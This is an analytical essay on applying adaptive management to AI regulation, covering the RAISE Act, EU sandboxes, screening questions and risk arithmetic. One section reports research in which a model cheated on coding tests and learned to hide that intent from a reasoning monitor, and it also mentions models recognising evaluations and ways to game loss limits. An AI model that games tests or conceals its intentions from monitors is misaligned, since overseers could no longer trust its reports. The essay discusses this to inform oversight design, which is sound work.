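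New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then revised it to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will issue yearly reports.

Incident reports can alert a regulator to a harm that nobody expected, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a law is working. The number of reports may rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, more people use them, or companies have become better at reporting. Regulators also lack a count from before the reporting duty began.

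### Sandboxes, expiry dates and staged licences

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, often under relaxed rules, so it looks more like an experiment than a yearly report does. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, after legislators postponed the deadline by a year. The 2026 revision also allows the AI Office to run one at EU level, with priority for smaller companies.

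The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which Osborne Clarke's text defines as covering the trial's objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. The definition does not mention a comparison group. Companies apply to take part, so those inside a sandbox may be more careful, or better funded, than those outside. The trial also mainly tests a product, so it may show that a diagnostic tool works safely under supervision but not whether the rule the authority relaxed was necessary.

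An authority could still build a comparison into a sandbox. If more suitable companies applied than it could admit, it could choose among them by lot and track both those admitted and those turned away. The Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning as one purpose of sandboxes, but it does not require such a comparison.

Legislators have other ways to keep rules open to revision. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which requires a new decision but not a study of how the law has worked. In staged drug licensing, a regulator approves a medicine on early evidence, sometimes for only a year at a time, on condition that the company completes further trials.

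### Can the law change and still be certain?

Frequent revision can conflict with legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge this risk and suggest publishing timetables for changes and allowing transition periods in which both the old and the new rules are valid. Schrepel replies that legal certainty does not require rules to stay the same, because people can predict changes if the law sets out which indicators start a review, when reviews take place and how changes are made.

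This is only a partial answer, because a company would know when a rule might change but not how. Published dates also help only if legislators keep to them. The final text of the AI Act's revision appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. A company that had prepared on time had already spent the money, while a slower competitor could now put off the expense.

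American administrative law presents a different obstacle. Robin Craig and J.B. Ruhl argue in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (2014) that most of its scrutiny comes before an agency makes a decision. The agency proposes a rule, answers public comments and assembles a record that can survive a lawsuit. Changing the rule later can mean repeating all of this, so the agency has good reason to study the question at length first and then leave the rule alone.

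Craig and Ruhl propose a model statute that creates a separate procedure for decisions suited to adaptive management. They do not think most agency decisions are suited to it. The public and the courts would scrutinise the agency's plan for monitoring and adjusting its policy. The agency could then adjust the policy within that plan under lighter procedures.

The AI Act already has a similar arrangement for some changes. Legislators have delegated these changes to the Commission for renewable five-year periods. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to object to each change, and it takes effect if neither does. The Commission can alter the high-risk list this way, but postponing the high-risk duties required ordinary legislation, which took eight months.

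### Trial and error, passive or active?

The table below counts an instrument as passive adaptive management if officials are supposed to update a single set of rules as evidence arrives. This test is lenient, because even passive adaptive management strictly requires a model that predicts what a policy will do, and none of these laws contains one.

| Instrument or proposal | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
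| AI Act's scheduled reviews | Passive | The Commission reconsiders one set of rules as evidence arrives |
| The 2026 delay of high-risk duties | Trial and error | Legislators changed the timetable before the duties had produced results |
| The 2026 bans on abusive images | Passive | Legislators responded to an observed harm |
| SB 53 | Passive | Yearly reports and recommendations can inform amendments |
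| RAISE Act | Passive, once in force | Incident reports and yearly reports can inform amendments |
| Sandboxes | Trial and error | The law requires no comparison group |
| Sunset clauses | Trial and error | Renewal need not depend on evidence |
| Staged drug licensing | Active for the drug, passive for the licence | Controlled trials test whether the drug works, and the regulator updates the licence |
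| Kolt and colleagues | Passive | Rules respond to feedback, without rival hypotheses |
| Reuel and Undheim | Trial and error, with monitoring | Governments try measures and revise those that fail |
| Schrepel | Mostly passive | Indicators start reviews; exempting some firms could become an active experiment |

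## Does AI regulation meet the conditions for learning from policy experiments?

Some AI rules suit policy experiments much better than others. A duty to report serious incidents, which the EU and California already impose, suits them fairly well, but a limit on training or releasing the most capable models is much harder to test this way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in November 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which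 the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

### Seven screening questions

Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer seven questions in writing before they call any programme adaptive management. The questions come from a 2009 guide that Williams and colleagues wrote for the US Department of the Interior. If any answer is no, the agency should consider another method. The table below applies the same questions to the two AI rules.

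| Question | Duty to report incidents | Limit on training or release |
|---|---|---|
| Does the regulator have legal authority? | Yes, in the EU and California | Partly: the EU can restrict a model in its own market but cannot stop training elsewhere |
| Does the decision recur? | Yes | Yes, with each new model, though no two models are alike |
| Can people with conflicting values agree on an objective? | Probably | Doubtful |
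| Is there a finite list of options? | Yes, such as deadlines and definitions | Yes, such as thresholds and waiting periods |
| Can scientists build plausible models of the effects? | Yes | Yes for the pace of development, no for the chance of catastrophe |
| Can monitoring test the predictions? | Only with an independent count of incidents | Yes in part, but it is getting harder |
| Can the regulator change course later? | Yes, though rules tend to persist | It can lift a limit, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public |

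Suppose California considered cutting its reporting deadline from 15 days to New York's 72 hours. One hypothesis is that officials would hear of problems in time to warn other companies. Another is that companies would send hurried reports with too little detail to be useful. Officials could check how many reports needed correcting and how often a warning went out in time. They would also need to count incidents independently of the companies, for example by randomly auditing their logs.

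People disagree even about the objective of a training limit. Johnson and Pine separate disagreements about what a policy will do from disagreements about how much each result matters. Researchers can include rival predictions in their models, and monitoring may show which is right. But monitoring won't settle how many delayed medical advances a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe would justify. For disputes like that, Johnson and Pine suggest scoring each option against several objectives to make the trade-offs visible.

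Some predictions about a limit on pretraining loss are testable. The limit might slow AI development, or developers might make the same progress by doing more reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Comparing finished models from before and after the limit would give some evidence of which outcome occurred.

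Nobody has a comparable model of how likely a new system is to cause a catastrophe. Johnson and Pine consider adaptive management unsuitable when uncertainty is "deep", meaning that people do not know what they do not know, and Kolt and colleagues describe the uncertainty about AI in the same terms. Johnson and Pine also rule out problems that the decision maker cannot control, for instance because several authorities pursue their own agendas. A government that limits training at home while developers continue abroad may lack that control.

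The measurements are becoming less reliable too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

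Most rules are hard to change for political reasons. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that agreement is hard to reach and that institutions then prefer to leave it alone. A training limit is hard to reverse for a different reason, because lifting it would not restore the conditions that existed before it. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better training methods while the limit prevents their use. If the regulator then lifted the limit, developers could catch up very quickly.

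So the reporting duty passes the screening if the regulator improves the monitoring. The training limit does not pass as a whole, although narrower questions about its effects do. In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a working paper for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, Rowell and Wiener (2026) recommend adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because regulators start with so little information. Their recommendation is compatible with the screening result because they mean periodic reviews and successive updates, which do not require rival models or a designed comparison. A regulator could review and update a training limit in this way without practicing adaptive management in Johnson and Pine's sense.

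### A handful of developers and one model everywhere

Walters and Holling found that the downsides of experimenting on a single, unique system often outweigh the value of what is learned. Frontier AI is close to being such a system. A few companies train the most capable models, and each typically releases the same model in many places at once. If one American state required more safety testing and its neighbour did not, people in both would use the same tested model, so regulators could learn nothing about the requirement by comparing the two states.

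Rules about how people use AI offer far more units to compare than rules about how companies develop it. Walters and Holling faced a similar mix of scales on the Columbia River. Lower catches at sea affected every salmon population at once, while managers could repeat large hatchery projects a few times and repair many small streams. They wanted a nested design that would separate the effects at each scale. An AI regulator could likewise randomly assign thousands of employers to different rules on human review of hiring software, compare developers' duties across a few jurisdictions, and accept that a worldwide training limit has no comparison group. Walters and Holling also suspected that crude measurements of many units would usually teach more than precise measurements of a few.

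But jurisdictions are not fully separate. A company that must inform New York within 72 hours has little reason to make California wait 15 days, so New York's rule may change what California receives. Users are not fully separate either, because many applications rely on the same few models. Kolt and colleagues expect failures in them to be correlated. If a hundred hospitals receive the same faulty update, their results are not independent, just as results from ten lakes are not independent when the same warm year affects them all.

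Staged releases avoid some of this. A developer could give a new model to a randomly chosen tenth of its customers for a month and compare them with the rest. The comparison could detect harms to the customers themselves, such as those from bad medical advice, but it would miss most of the harm from a cyberattack, whose victims may never have used the model.

### Will the answer arrive too late?

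The duck programme needed about a decade to learn how strongly population density affects breeding. AI may change too much in that time for the answer to be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a one-year trial would cover about as much improvement on this measure as seven years did before.

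Rapid change weakens the case for large trials most, as the earlier ten-unit example shows. Treating one unit for a year cost 0.15 and brought an expected gain of 0.30 in each later year, so the trial breaks even if the answer stays useful for six months afterward. Treating all ten units cost 1.50 and gained 0.96 a year, so the answer would have to stay useful for about 19 months to break even.

The acceleration in loss may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) attributes it largely to OpenAI catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. If so, progress could slow once OpenAI has caught up. As with the two Fraser River curves, a one-off catch-up and a lasting acceleration both fit the existing records but lead to different predictions.

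Evidence from other measures is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed this to models trained to reason before answering. But two broader capability indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its own, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

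Regulators can also choose questions whose answers will outlast a particular model. For example, they can test whether a short deadline makes companies report sooner, or whether tired reviewers approve whatever the software recommends. The answers depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly than models. AI also produces data much faster than duck management, where crews count mallards once a year. A widely used model may handle millions of requests in a day, so a trial lasting a few weeks could be enough to study common harms, though not rare disasters.

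### When the measured start to react

Unlike mallards, which do not try to influence the survey, companies can anticipate what a regulator will count, and training can teach a model to hide behaviour that its developer penalises.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised it for writing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a significant rate. Anyone who counted only the stated intentions would have seen an improvement. Incident reports have the same weakness. If a regulator punishes companies for the incidents they report, reports may fall without any fall in incidents.

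Developers can also manipulate pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit based on loss. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data.

Even without cheating, loss can rank models wrongly. Kaplan gives an example, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has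 evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Rowell and Wiener call a risk "reactive" when companies or technologies respond to a rule by getting round it, or when the rule provokes a backlash. They want regulators to try to prevent harm and also prepare to cope with whatever harm remains.

Regulators can still learn when companies react to a rule, by treating that reaction as one of the rival hypotheses. If a new penalty reduces incidents, then complaints, insurance claims and incidents found in random audits should fall along with companies' own reports. If only the reports fall, companies are probably hiding more. Kaplan would similarly supplement loss with measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst gaming,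 and developers could then amend the standard. Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, but someone outside the company must still be able to check them.

### How much risk is an answer worth?

The ten-unit example left out the possibility that some AI experiments do permanent harm. The figures below add that possibility to show how much it matters. They are illustrative and do not come from Walters and Holling.

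At even odds between the two hypotheses, knowing which was true was worth up to 1.0 a year, or 20 over 20 years. Ten units under the baseline policy yield 200 over the same period. If a trial might destroy all of that, the chance of it doing so must be less than about 10% to keep the expected loss below the 20 that perfect information is worth. If the disaster also harmed people outside the system, and the loss were a hundred times larger, the limit would be about 0.1%.

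Real trials provide imperfect information. The table subtracts the cost of a one-year trial from its expected gains over the following 19 years.

| Source of information | Net value over 20 years | Highest acceptable chance of losing 200 | Highest acceptable chance of losing 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 20 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trial on ten units | 16.7 | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| Trial on one unit | 5.6 | 2.8% | 0.03% |

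A regulator would then have to show that the chance of disaster was that low. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance is below 10%, the regulator would need about 30 comparable trials without a disaster. For 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. OpenAI's published record of loss covers 13 models, none quite like the others. The regulator would have to rely on engineering arguments and laboratory tests, and could not check most of them against outcomes.

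This arithmetic treats the present policy as safe, which it may not be. Developers already release stronger models every few months, usually without a comparison group. The calculation should include only the risk that a trial adds to present practice. If present practice carried a 1% chance of catastrophe and a trial raised it to 1.05%, the added risk would be 0.05 percentage points. A trial of stricter rules might lower the risk. Its main drawback would be delayed benefits, many of which people could still enjoy later, though some patients could die waiting for a treatment.

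Regulators therefore have reason to begin with restrictions and loosen them as evidence arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a related result with an economic model in which society gradually learns how dangerous a technology is. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. For extreme risks, Rowell and Wiener advise regulators to specify the possible disaster first and work through scenarios before any sign of it appears. Officials can use these scenarios to prepare for a disaster, but not to learn how probable it is.

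### Acting before the evidence is complete

People disagree about whether to regulate AI before the evidence is in. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They compare today's calls for evidence with the arguments that helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose starting with rules that help people find and study the risks.

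Wansley (2016) argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* that American agencies put off regulating new technologies, such as electronic cigarettes and self-driving cars, because they need a lot of information to justify a rule. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political power, so by the time an agency has its evidence, it may have missed the easiest moment to act.

Kolt and colleagues argue for early action on the grounds that when a harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards often just adds up. If a harm doubled every month, waiting six months would make it 64 times as large, whereas six months of safeguards would be about six times as burdensome as one month. They compare acting early to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before anyone knows how serious the disease is.

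The argument is convincing for an AI system that controls a power grid, where one failure can cause others. It is weaker as a general rule, because most software errors do not grow exponentially. Lost benefits can also compound. If AI speeds up research, delaying it postpones the first discoveries and every later one that builds on them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that precaution gives up the gains from new technology, and they limit their argument to risks likely to spread quickly and do grave damage.

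Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, look for policies that produce evidence as well as respond to it, such as those that encourage tests before release and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith. People who disagree about training limits could still support these measures, which cost little and are easy to reverse. But regulators also need evidence about the useful products that a rule kept companies from building. Incident reports leave these out, so a regulator who learns only from incidents will see reasons to tighten the rules much more often than reasons to relax them.
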